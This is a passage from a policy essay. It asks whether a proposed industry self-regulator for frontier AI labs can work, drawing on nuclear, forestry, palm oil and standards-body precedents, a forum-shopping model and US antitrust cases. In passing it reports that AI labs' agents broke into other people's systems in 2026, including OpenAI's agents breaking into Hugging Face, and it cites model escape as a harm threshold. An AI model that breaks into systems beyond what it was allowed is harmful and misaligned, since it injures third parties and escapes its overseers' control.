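These cases suggest that self-regulation works when the members are few and share a reputation, somebody can punish those who fall behind, and a regulator is ready to step in. Three industries are a small sample, though, and conditions identified after the fact will tend to fit the cases. The chemical industry also had a federal regulator, so having one isn't enough. Many of the releases that King and Lenox measured were legal, so a firm could neglect Responsible Care without getting in trouble with the government.

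The labs partly share a reputation, because officials tend to treat them as a group. In June the US government froze Anthropic's models and then pressed OpenAI to limit its own. After a summer of incidents, the Federal Trade Commission said it had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, according to *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, an October Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

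A moderate accident at one lab may bring its competitors business, because a bank that loses confidence in one lab's model can buy another's. No utility gained customers from Three Mile Island. A true catastrophe would probably hurt all the labs, but Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) noted in November that no incident the leading labs had disclosed had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Nuclear utilities, by contrast, founded INPO after Three Mile Island.

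Banks are in a similar position, since a panic can spread from one to the others while each profits from taking risks. In *Wall Street as Community of Fate*, a law review article, Saule Omarova argues for industry-wide self-regulation to prevent financial crises. But she thought the industry lacked the incentives to build such a system, and that the government would have to create those incentives.

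An industry body for frontier AI would clearly have **few members**. Thomas would start with developers whose models took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold. A few companies can agree on a test more easily than thousands of brokers can.

But a small membership helps only if it includes everyone who could cause the disaster. Every nuclear utility in the country belonged to INPO. SAFA would start without Meta, whose chief executive rejects the idea, and reports mention no role for Musk's company or any Chinese developer. A small group is also hard to discipline. If the three labs paid equal shares, one that resigned in protest would take a third of the budget with it. Thomas suggests funding his version by charging companies that supply computing power, partly so that no single developer can use its contribution as leverage.

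SAFA's founders have not announced any sanctions. They could copy INPO's simplest one by showing each lab's audit results to the heads of the other two. But from an honest audit of an unreleased model, those heads would learn what a competitor was about to launch. Most utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies, so they could show each other their worst problems without losing customers. SAFA would have to remove the commercially useful parts of each audit while leaving in enough to embarrass the lab. Insurers can't yet do what the nuclear mutual did either, because they have so few claims to work from.

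**A regulator in reserve.** Some of this oversight exists at state level. *United States*, a guide to the emerging rules by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists California's law, in force since January 2026; New York's, which takes effect in January 2027; and annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028. In Congress, several bills would add mandatory audits or a way to suspend dangerous systems, but none had passed by late November.

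One competing proposal, a draft that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress, would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. Officials could do so only if they could foresee the model soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or killing or badly hurting more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its escape from its developer's control. According to Baker Botts, the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. This would give the government a real power, but a narrower one than the nuclear regulator has. That regulator shut Peach Bottom because plant staff were asleep, and did not have to show that an accident of a particular size was coming.

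The federal government can already act, as it did in June with an export-control order against Anthropic, and the threat of another may well frighten a lab into better behaviour. But that threat is a poor substitute for the nuclear regulator, because labs have less idea what would trigger an order than utilities had of what would get a plant closed. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A lab could reasonably conclude that its relations with the White House matter more than its score on a SAFA test.

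So the labs clearly meet only one of the four conditions, small numbers, and that assumes the absent developers don't matter much. They partly meet two others and have yet to decide on the fourth. This puts SAFA ahead of early Responsible Care but far behind INPO.

### The case for letting the labs do it

People who favour a self-regulator mostly argue from speed and expertise. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) says frontier AI moves on a different timescale from conventional federal rulemaking. The labs know how their models fail and can rewrite a test when a model learns to beat it. They can also afford the engineers who write the tests. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year. Congress could in theory let an agency pay that, but he points out that it never has.

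A common body could also help labs that already want to test longer before launch. An earlier Lawfare article describes AI risk as a collective action problem. Each lab might prefer to test for another month, but it worries that a competitor will launch first. If all of them must wait, no lab falls behind the others by waiting.

Labs sometimes hold back on their own. Grande (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had pointed to their companies' voluntary pauses in testing and releasing models. The pauses are evidence of good faith, or at least of caution. But each company decided for itself when to pause and resume, and both leaders mentioned the pauses while asking for stricter rules for everyone.

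Thomas argues that a private board that only its own members can dismiss may be better protected from political pressure than a federal agency, since the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. This is a serious point for anyone who distrusts the party in power. But Thomas is arguing for a private body with a government above it. He would let a federal supervisor veto board members, reject rules, and write its own rules if the private body failed to. The main arguments for self-regulation therefore support a different arrangement from SAFA as reported.

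However, supervision would make the body somewhat slower. If it has to wait up to 240 days for approval of a new hacking test, it will spend most of its time testing for outdated attacks. The Cato Institute proposes that private evaluators write and update tests freely, while a federal agency makes or promptly reviews any decision to punish a lab or block a release. It also proposes several specialised evaluators instead of one, which raises the problem of labs shopping for the easiest. Dividing the work this way seems right even with a single evaluator, because a better test harms nobody by taking effect immediately, while wrongly blocking a model can cost a company a great deal.

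### The case against

David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press in October 2026 that self-policing by the leading labs worried him. "This is no substitute for hard law," he said, shortly after the White House obtained a voluntary accord from six companies. He added that the time between generations of models is now measured in weeks.

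Supporters of self-regulation cite the same pace as a reason to keep the government out of the details. Robinson's point about pace is more worrying for SAFA because peer pressure works slowly. At Peach Bottom, it had failed for years before the regulator acted. A lab that ignored its peers for even six months could release several models in that time.

Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission who now helps run the non-profit AI Now, told the same reporter that self-regulation by these companies has "failed to work". That would be too strong a claim about all industries, because INPO probably did work. The record on AI is short, but the labs have made voluntary promises since 2023, and their agents still broke into other people's systems in 2026.

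Who pays the evaluators is another problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares labs that fund their own evaluators with the banks that paid rating agencies to grade their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. An agency that was too strict lost the client. The article proposes that only neutral funders should pay to define what "safe" and "tested" mean, while the labs pay for shared testing equipment. It also warns that evaluators today see only what a lab chooses to show them, under a confidentiality agreement and one release at a time. SAFA could fix this for its members by making access a condition of joining, but a lab that disliked the terms could leave.

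Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) that self-regulators could be one piece of AI regulation but never all of it. This view fits the evidence from brokers and nuclear plants better than relying on self-regulation alone or rejecting it entirely.

Some government oversight might be possible without waiting for Congress. Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies, to set up an early version of the body. The body would write testing guidelines and send them to CAISI for approval, and federal agencies would buy AI only from developers that followed them. CAISI could then reject tests that were too easy, and a lab that left would lose its government customers, though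 this wouldn't stop a lab that didn't need them.

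## Do rival standards bodies make standards stricter or weaker?

A lab that leaves one standards body can still get a certificate if it can take its model to another. Economists call choosing the body most likely to approve what one already does *forum shopping*, and it is the main reason to expect competition to weaken standards. But a certificate is worthless to a company if nobody trusts it, so a body that is too lenient will lose customers. In forestry, competition from a stricter certification scheme led an industry-run one to tighten its rules several times.

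### The friendliest body that buyers still believe

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) models the choice of a standards body as a game in three stages. A sponsor, anyone seeking approval for a technology or an idea, picks a certifier. The certifier studies the proposal and endorses or rejects it, perhaps after demanding changes. Users then decide whether to adopt it. Certifiers differ in how much they care about the sponsor's interests compared with the users'. A tough certifier is more likely to refuse, but its approval persuades more users.

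Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, give a simple version of the mathematics. A user who adopts the proposal gains *a* + *b* + *c*. Everyone knows *a*, the proposal's general appeal. Only the certifier can discover *b*, its hidden quality. The sponsor's concessions to users, such as free use of its patents, are *c*. The certifier endorses the proposal if

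*a* + *b* + *c* + *απ* ≥ 0,

where *π* is the sponsor's profit and *α* is the weight that the certifier gives it. A certifier with an *α* of zero cares only about users. One with a high *α* will endorse a proposal that is somewhat bad for users if the sponsor gains enough. Users know this, so they trust its endorsement less.

To illustrate how the sponsor chooses a certifier, suppose that *b* is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, the sponsor makes no concessions, and its profit from adoption is 1. The certifier then approves any proposal whose *b* is at least −*a* − *α*. The average *b* among approved proposals is (1 − *a* − *α*)/2, and users adopt if *a* plus that average is at least zero, which means *α* ≤ 1 + *a*. The most lenient certifier that a sponsor with a weak proposal (*a* = −0.5) can use has an *α* of 0.5 and approves the proposal half the time. With a stronger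 proposal (*a* = −0.2), the sponsor can use a certifier with an *α* of 0.8 and wins approval 80 per cent of the time.

So a sponsor with a better reputation can choose a more lenient certifier. This is a problem for SAFA, because large customers already buy models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the three might not need a very demanding body to reassure them. An unknown developer would need a stricter one. The same reasoning suggests that a lab whose reputation has suffered should want a stricter certifier than it did before, and this arguably applies to OpenAI because its agents broke into Hugging Face.

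Lerner and Tirole also conclude that regulation cannot improve on the sponsor's choice when a proposal is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation does harm when the proposal is very attractive. These conclusions should not reassure anyone about cyberattacks, because the theory considers only sponsors, certifiers and users, and a hospital attacked with a certified AI model may be none of them. The theory is more useful for predicting what the labs will do than for deciding whether to allow it.

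### When a lenient certificate is enough

The same logic applies to certificates for AI models, again with invented numbers. Buyers accept a certificate if at least 90 per cent of the models carrying it are safe. Body A is strict and passes 95 per cent of safe models and 10 per cent of unsafe ones. Body B passes all safe models and half of unsafe ones.

If A examines 1,000 models, of which 700 are safe, it certifies 665 safe models and 30 unsafe ones, so 95.7 per cent of the models it certifies are safe. B certifies all 700 safe models but also 150 unsafe ones, so 82.4 per cent of the models it certifies are safe. Buyers accept A's certificate and ignore B's, so a developer has to go to A even though B would be more likely to approve its model.

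B's certificate is enough for a well-known developer, because buyers already trust the developer's models at 85 per cent and the certificate raises that figure to 91.9 per cent.

| | Buyers' trust beforehand: 70% | Buyers' trust beforehand: 85% |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe, if A certifies the model** | 95.7% | 98.2% |
| **Safe, if B certifies the model** | 82.4% | 91.9% |
| **Chance that A approves** | 69.5% | 82.3% |
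| **Chance that B approves** | 85.0% | 92.5% |

The developer in the right-hand column gains nothing from A's extra rigour, because buyers accept either certificate and B approves more often. B's certificate is enough for any developer that buyers trust at about 82 per cent or more. Developers trusted at between 49 and 82 per cent need A's certificate, and below 49 per cent neither certificate helps. B's leniency still puts people outside the sale at risk. Out of 1,000 models from developers trusted at 85 per cent, B would approve 75 unsafe ones and A only 15.

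All of this assumes that buyers know which body issued a certificate. If they see only the word "certified", and each body examines half of the models in the 70 per cent case, 88.3 per cent of certified models are safe. That is below the buyers' limit, so they stop accepting any certificate. A's members lose acceptance even though they paid for a harder test, which gives them good reason to switch to B or drop certification.

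B does not ruin the shared label as long as A examines at least about 62 per cent of the models, because the average then stays above 90 per cent. B's clients benefit from A's reputation, much as heavy polluters could benefit from belonging to Responsible Care. But every developer who notices this has a reason to move to B, and each move lowers the average towards 90 per cent.

### Testing the theory on real standards bodies

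Chiao and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 60 standards bodies, mostly in information technology, telecommunications and electronics. They scored each body from zero to four for friendliness to sponsors, giving one point each for being a special interest group (a type that often admits only owners of relevant patents), having only corporate members, letting a simple majority approve a standard, and having been founded after 1995. They also scored the concessions each body demanded, based on whether sponsors had to license their patents freely or on reasonable terms, and whether they had to accept a formal process for settling disputes.

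Friendlier bodies demanded less, with a correlation of −0.53 between the two scores, and the relationship held after the researchers controlled for the type of technology. Bodies that required free licences averaged 0.6 on the friendliness scale, compared with 1.6 for the rest. Friendly bodies were also more common in fields where standards had reached a late stage of development. The researchers took that maturity as a sign that the proposals were attractive, so this result also fits the theory, though the measure is rather indirect.

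The study's sample left out bodies that had already closed and recorded rules as they stood in October 2002, so it can't show whether a body became more lenient when a competitor appeared. Only about 9 per cent of the bodies, roughly five, had a formal process for disputes. The main limitation is that the study measured what patent owners had to give up, and a body can be generous to patent owners while setting a demanding technical standard. The study supports the claim that sponsors and bodies match up as the theory predicts, but it doesn't show that competition makes products less safe.

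The pattern was also weaker in fields with fewer bodies. On average, a body in the sample had about 14 others in its field, while frontier AI has a handful at most. Chiao and colleagues explain that when sponsors have few bodies to choose from, a friendly body may have to demand large concessions before users will believe its approval of a weak proposal. A tougher body may ask for less to attract sponsors with strong proposals. So SAFA's industry membership is not enough to predict that its rules will be lax. According to *Certifying New Technologies*, a body also works as a certifier only if it gives enough weight to users.

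A developer refused by one body can also try another. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) studies sellers who apply to lower-ranked certifiers after higher-ranked ones reject them, and examines why certifiers often keep the names of failed applicants secret. One reason is that applicants want to avoid the stigma of rejection. Another is that secrecy strengthens the top certifier's market position by making lower-ranked certificates look worse, since buyers may suspect that a higher-ranked certifier rejected their holders.

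Keeping refusals secret would be risky in AI. A lab whose model failed SAFA's test three weeks before launch could take it to a more lenient body, and customers would see only the certificate it eventually got. Publishing refusals would make this harder, but it might also discourage labs from submitting their riskiest models, at least while submission is voluntary. A body would probably do better to publish a refusal only when the lab releases the model anyway.

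### How the timber industry's code got tougher

Forest certification is the best-studied case of rivalry between private standards. Governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992. A year later, environmental groups, businesses and other organisations launched the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies wood from well-managed forests. Its environmental, social and economic members each hold a third of the votes, split equally between richer and poorer countries, and rule changes need a supermajority. Independent auditors check each certified forest every year, carry out a fuller audit every five years, and publish summaries of their findings.

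The trade association for American forest companies started its own scheme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), within two years. Its first code had less than a page of principles and three pages of suggested measures. Companies didn't have to hire an outside auditor, publish their results or meet any particular target, and environmental groups had no say in the rules.

Many companies joined the SFI to avoid the FSC, which is consistent with forum shopping. But the association revised the SFI's code five times between 1998 and 2002, tightening the rules on performance and outside auditing. It also handed control to a separate board of 15, on which the industry had only a third of the seats. Conservation groups had another third, and the rest went to academics, loggers, small landowners and others in forestry.

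Retailers were largely responsible. In the early 1990s, campaigners targeted B&Q, a British home improvement chain, for selling tropical hardwood. Its staff found 25 different sustainability claims on products in its stores, and some suppliers couldn't say which country their timber came from. B&Q decided to favour wood with an FSC label. IKEA and the American chain Home Depot adopted similar policies after protests. From then on, a timber company with only an industry certificate risked losing very large customers.

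Under pressure from campaigners, retailers, government purchasing offices and industry associations then compared the schemes in public to decide which were as good as the FSC's. *Assembling an Experimentalist Regime* (Overdevest and Zeitlin, 2012) calls this "benchmarking for equivalence". A scheme that did badly had to justify its rules or change them. The FSC had to adapt too, by making certification cheaper and more practical. Overdevest and Zeitlin argue that without this public comparison the schemes could easily have competed by lowering their standards.

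It is hard to be sure how much of the Sustainable Forestry Initiative's (SFI) improvement was due to competition from the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), since protests alone might have forced some changes. But people who worked on forest conservation, including some who still thought the SFI was too weak, gave the FSC much of the credit. The comparison with the stricter FSC also explains why a trade association would keep tightening a code that its members had already accepted.

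However, the strict scheme, the FSC, did not win the market. By 2003 it covered 17 million acres in the US and Canada combined, while the SFI covered about 95 million in North America. Cashore, Auld and Newsom (2004), in *Governing through markets*, compare the rivalry in British Columbia, the US, Germany, the UK and Sweden, and find that it went differently in each. At about that time, more than half of Sweden's forests were FSC-certified, but only around 3 per cent of the wood available to US retailers was. IKEA's policy was to buy at least the share of FSC wood that each market offered, which meant at least half of its wood in Sweden but 3 per cent in the US. Even a committed buyer had trouble demanding a strict label that few suppliers held. B&Q eventually got 80 per cent of its wood products from FSC sources, but this took about ten years and forced it to replace most of its suppliers.

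The rules themselves also still differed. Overdevest and Zeitlin describe the two sides as converging but still some distance apart on key issues. In the US, the schemes still had different limits on how large an area a company could clear at once and how close to a stream it could log. Across 48 social and environmental issues, both American rulebooks became more detailed over time, but the FSC's grew faster, so the gap in detail widened. The FSC's additions were also more likely to cost companies money, while some of the SFI's may even have benefited them.

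A rulebook can cover more subjects, specify more precisely how to comply, or demand a better result. Only demanding a better result necessarily makes it stricter in the way that matters to someone living near the forest. SAFA could add ten duties to document tests without changing the limit on how much help a model may give an attacker. Anyone judging whether competition had improved SAFA's standards would need to look at that limit first.

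### Palm oil, and the other ways rivalry can go

Forestry may have been a lucky case. *Ratcheting up Private Standards by Exploiting Coopetition* (Jespersen, Grabs and Gallemore, 2024) reviews the research on competing private standards and finds support for nearly every possible result. In some industries competitors improved each other's standards, and in others each scheme settled into its own niche. Sometimes the fear of losing members prevented improvement or started a race to the bottom. Strict and lenient schemes have also converged on a moderate standard.

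Jespersen and colleagues studied the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, whose members include growers, traders, manufacturers, retailers and campaign groups. In 2009, a proposal to limit planting on forest land and peat nearly made the growers walk out. In 2018, the members approved far stricter rules with much less trouble. Drawing on more than 160 interviews, the researchers trace the change to work that some members had done outside the organisation.

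Campaigners had pressured leading companies one by one, so each wanted to look better than its competitors. These companies then used contacts they had made at the Roundtable to cooperate on a new method for deciding which land counts as forest, partly from satellite data. By the time the Roundtable reviewed its rules, other members had seen the method in use. Members who had invested heavily in the Roundtable preferred to adopt the method rather than let their own standard lose credibility.

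Two AI labs could do something similar by agreeing on a harder cyberattack test, using it for a year and then bringing it to SAFA. The other members would be voting on a test with a record instead of a risky new idea. Still, palm oil is one case, and the researchers picked it because the standard had become stricter. A stricter standard also doesn't guarantee better results, since studies of certification under the Roundtable's earlier rules had found that it reduced forest loss little or only modestly.

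### Why agreement slows down as the stakes rise

A standards body can also lose to a rival because it is slow. Chiao and colleagues note that consortia had in many cases replaced formal national and international bodies in technology over the 15 years before their study.

Part of the delay comes from bargaining. If two companies each want a committee to choose their own technology, both may hold out, hoping the other will give in. Economists call this a war of attrition. In a 1996 model by the economist Joseph Farrell, the better technology wins, but the wait is longer when the companies have more at stake.

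In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), Timothy Simcoe tested whether commercial conflict slows agreement at the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose volunteers write many of the internet's technical specifications. Its committees took increasingly long to agree between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became a business, but the technology also became more complicated over that period. To separate the two explanations, Simcoe compared proposed standards with the organisation's informational and experimental documents, which companies had much less reason to fight over. He estimated each committee's commercial involvement from participants' e-mail addresses. Greater involvement was associated with longer delays for proposed standards relative to the other documents, which suggests that commercial conflict was a cause of the slowdown.

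SAFA would start with only three companies, which should make agreement easier, but each could lose a great deal from a badly timed test. The problem is also worse for AI than for internet standards, where companies on a committee usually want some standard in the end because their products have to work together. A lab can sell its model without any safety standard, so it loses very little by dragging out the discussion of a proposed threshold it dislikes.

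Competition might help with this. In an older model by Farrell and Garth Saloner, a committee is more likely than the market to reach a good result but usually takes longer. A mix, in which companies negotiate but can also go ahead on their own, tends to do better than either. A credible threat that someone else will publish a test first could therefore push SAFA's members to finish theirs. Competition would be less welcome if the first test published was easy and customers got used to it.

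### Would AI buyers notice the difference?

It is too early to measure how the rivalry between SAFA and the Open Secure AI Alliance affects safety standards. By early December 2026, SAFA had not launched and the alliance was not certifying models. They hardly compete on strictness yet, because SAFA is planning tests and the alliance mostly shares software. That would change if the alliance, or a new body, offered a certificate to developers who disliked SAFA's.

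In forestry, critics of the industry helped found the FSC, a strict scheme, and the SFI had to justify every difference between the two. Frontier AI has no comparable scheme. SAFA and the alliance both come from companies that sell AI models or make money when others use them. Competition between them could still produce better tools and faster incident reporting, but neither has an obvious reason to embarrass the other by setting a much harder test.

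**Comparing the labels** would also be harder for AI than for forestry. Anyone can read a rule on how much forest a company may clear, and can check compliance from the air. Secret tests of the kind Hassabis proposed are harder to game, but a buyer who can't see them can't easily tell a strict body from a lenient one.

A third party, perhaps CAISI, could get round this by giving every standards body the same set of reference models, including some that researchers had deliberately made dangerous, and publishing how many of the dangerous ones each body passed. In the earlier example, this would show A's 10 per cent and B's 50 per cent without revealing any test questions. The reference models would need frequent replacement, and their dangers might not resemble those in real products. But even a rough comparison would be more useful to a bank than two certificates with similar names.

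The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, has graded AI companies' safety practices since 2024, and it or a similar group could grade standards bodies in the same way. But B&Q had an easy choice, because several of the best-known environmental groups had backed the FSC from the start. AI campaigners are as divided over open models as the companies are, so a buyer who relied on such grades would first have to decide which campaigners to believe.

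The closest counterparts to B&Q are the big cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell access to models from many developers. If one of them required a certificate for every powerful model it offered, most developers would have to get one. But B&Q had not founded a certification scheme of its own, whereas Google is planning SAFA and Amazon and Microsoft belong to the alliance, so each would be judging a body it had an interest in promoting. A large bank or a government purchasing office would be more neutral, and both have good reason to worry about being hit by cyberattacks.

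Such a buyer would need to word its requirement carefully. If a ministry asked only for a certificate from "a recognised body", and recognised both A and B, every well-known developer would go to B. If the ministry accepted only bodies that pass no more than 15 per cent of the dangerous reference models, B would have to tighten its test or lose those developers.

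## Is joint standard-setting by the leading labs a cartel?

Rival standards bodies can discipline each other only while the companies behind them keep competing. Some critics of SAFA suspect that its three founders would rather stop competing. They call the project a *cartel*, a group of competitors who agree to limit what they sell so that they all earn more. Others fear *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape the rules that should restrain them, often at the expense of smaller competitors. The labs could do either without the other. They might write a fair test but secretly agree to delay their releases, or write a test that only they can afford and still compete fiercely with each other.

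### The case against the labs

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, made both accusations on 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei called for a slowdown. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepts that AI carries real risks and needs guardrails. But he objects that a handful of dominant American companies want to write the world's safety rules, decide how fast the technology advances, and get relief from competition law while they do it.

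He gives two precedents. In 1975 the SEC needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules, so it designated three rating agencies and never published criteria for others to qualify. In 2000 there were still only three, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition rules by arguing that cars were too complex and dangerous for just anyone to sell and service.

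Gomez leaves out that the SEC designated several more agencies, which then merged. The comparison still works, though it fits SAFA's plan to certify auditors better than the labs. If a law required an audit from a SAFA-certified firm, a new audit firm would need permission from a body that the audited companies had founded.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for barriers to entry that would protect incumbents, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The combination matters because a private slowdown among three labs would probably fail as a cartel. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over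 four months, so a six-month pause by the leaders alone would let the others catch up. To profit from slowing down, the labs would need a rule that also slowed everyone else.

Only a month earlier, Ferguson had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to new models appearing almost weekly, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). That is consistent with his later suspicion, since customers lose more from an agreement not to compete when the companies had really been competing.

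Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, thinks many people in the industry are sincere about safety. But he also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper models, and he told Tom's Hardware that governments should not let them form a "safety cartel" (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). A rule that preserves the current ranking of companies threatens the leader least, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow, with two profitable quarters behind it and a stock market listing ahead.

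The critics have interests too. Cohere sells governments and regulated companies AI that no foreign supplier can switch off, so it could gain customers who come to distrust the big American labs. Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026) reports that Cohere's merger with the German company Aleph Alpha values the two at roughly $20 billion. Gomez and Amodei both have a stake in this dispute, but that doesn't make either of them wrong.

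Trump also rejected the labs' requests, writing that strong regulation would drive the companies asking for it into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). His objection is hard to reconcile with the claim that the same rules would protect the leading labs from competition.

### What the labs reply

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture. He wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He concedes that some of this coordination is "legally challenging, and will require government support".

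The support he had in mind included an exemption from antitrust law. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him asking the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which officials would not have to join. He didn't think standards had to wait for the waiver. Because legislation is slow, he wrote, companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He expected that the outside evaluators he had proposed would make the companies' promises verifiable.

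OpenAI's Altman wrote that the company would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but could begin work without an antitrust exemption. His colleague Lehane said OpenAI's talks with Anthropic and Google did not need one either. The talks appeared to be about cooperating on safety, not agreeing to slow down, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

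Amodei and OpenAI may disagree less than they seem to. Competitors who agree on a common test can still compete on price, quality and speed, so "cartel" is a poor description of them. The word fits much better when competitors agree on how quickly to improve their products, whatever their reasons. OpenAI says it can agree on common tests without a waiver, while Amodei wants legal cover for agreements on pace. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption" to pursue a coordinated slowdown, which doesn't sound like the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

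### What an audit bill does to a small competitor

The charge of regulatory capture depends on which companies can afford to comply with the rules. A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the same rule hurts its competitors more, a strategy economists call *raising rivals' costs*.

Suppose every AI developer had to buy an outside audit at a hypothetical price of $10 million a year. In May 2026 Anthropic put its revenue run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $47 billion, so the audit would cost it about 0.02 per cent of revenue. A company with revenue of $200 million would pay 5 per cent, which could easily be its whole profit. Cohere's annual recurring revenue had reportedly reached $240 million when BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric* appeared, so it would pay about 4 per cent.

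The large company might even come out ahead. If the small one closes and a tenth of its sales ($20 million) moves to the large one at a 50% profit margin, that profit covers the cost of the large company's own audit. This can happen even if everyone who supported the audit cared only about safety.

By contrast, a 30-day wait before launch costs any company about 8 per cent of a new model's first-year sales, whether those would have been $200 million or $20 billion. But an established lab can sell its older models in the meantime, while a start-up whose only product is the delayed model has nothing to sell.

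Most proposals would exempt some developers. According to Baker Botts, the framework Anthropic published in June 2026 would spare most companies. It would apply to a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Saxena (2026) writes in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would set duties according to what a system can do. WLRN's summary says the bill's audits would depend on a company's revenue and resources, so the bill may combine the two approaches. The table shows what the imaginary $10 million audit would cost under each approach, as a share of revenue.

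| Company | No exemption | Exempt if revenue is below $500 million | Exempt if no model is dangerously capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$200 million, ordinary models** | 5% | Nothing | Nothing |
| **$200 million, one dangerously capable model** | 5% | Nothing | 5% |
| **$47 billion, dangerously capable models** | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

An exemption based on revenue would spare Cohere for now, which weakens the claim that Anthropic's framework is meant to crush firms like it. But it would also let a small company release a dangerous model without an audit, unless the research limit applied. And a company whose revenue grew from $499 million to $501 million would face the full cost of compliance at once. An exemption based on capability would require an audit of the dangerous model, but complying would cost a small developer 235 times as much as Anthropic, relative to its size.

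It would be better to require audits based on a model's capability and charge for them based on a company's revenue. If the two companies in the bottom rows split the $20 million cost of their audits in proportion to revenue, the small one would pay about $85,000. The largest labs would then be the auditors' main source of money, so someone independent would have to hire the auditors.

None of these arrangements resolves Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules. Lawfare has noted Amodei's repeated wish to spare small companies that are not at the frontier, and he may well mean it. But three competitors can later withdraw an exemption they grant, so a statutory exemption protects a small company much better than one in SAFA's rulebook.

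### What US law says about competitors who write standards

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without hearing any justification. Price-fixing is one of these, and an agreement to limit output is usually another.

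Safety standards normally get the more lenient antitrust treatment because they can help buyers choose products and trust new ones. Two Supreme Court cases show how a standards body can lose that treatment.

The first concerned conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires inside buildings. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was deciding whether to approve plastic conduit in its electrical code, which many states and cities copy into law. An expert panel had already backed the proposal, but steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join the association, attend its annual meeting and vote no. Allied Tube, the largest of these companies, signed up 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. The members rejected the proposal by 394 votes to 390.

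The steel makers had broken none of the association's rules. They argued that they were trying to influence legislation, which competitors may lawfully do together. The Court rejected this defence in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) because the steel makers had acted through a private body whose members had a financial stake in the vote. It did defend private standards based on objective expert judgement, as long as the procedures stop members with a stake from biasing the result.

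If SAFA's founders held all the votes, they wouldn't need to pack a meeting to pass a rule. They could adopt one that open-weight developers couldn't meet, such as the one requiring developers to monitor use and withdraw dangerous models. If a limit on harm would have worked as well, an excluded developer could make much the same argument as the plastic conduit maker.

In the other case, two leaders of a standards subcommittee used their positions to help one company against a competitor. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit, writes the main US safety code for boilers. In 1971 a small company called Hydrolevel was winning customers with a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. Executives at the market leader, McDonnell & Miller, arranged for someone to ask ASME whether a device like Hydrolevel's met the code. One of these executives was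 vice-chairman of the responsible subcommittee. Its chairman, who had helped plan the inquiry, wrote a reply suggesting that the device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used the reply to discourage Hydrolevel's customers.

The Court held ASME liable in *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982) because the volunteers had used the authority that the society gave them, even though its leaders had not approved the scheme and it gained nothing from it. For SAFA, the danger would come from small decisions, such as an informal letter from an engineer on loan from a lab saying that a competitor's model probably fails the cyberattack test. SAFA should have its own staff interpret the standards in writing, with a right of appeal.

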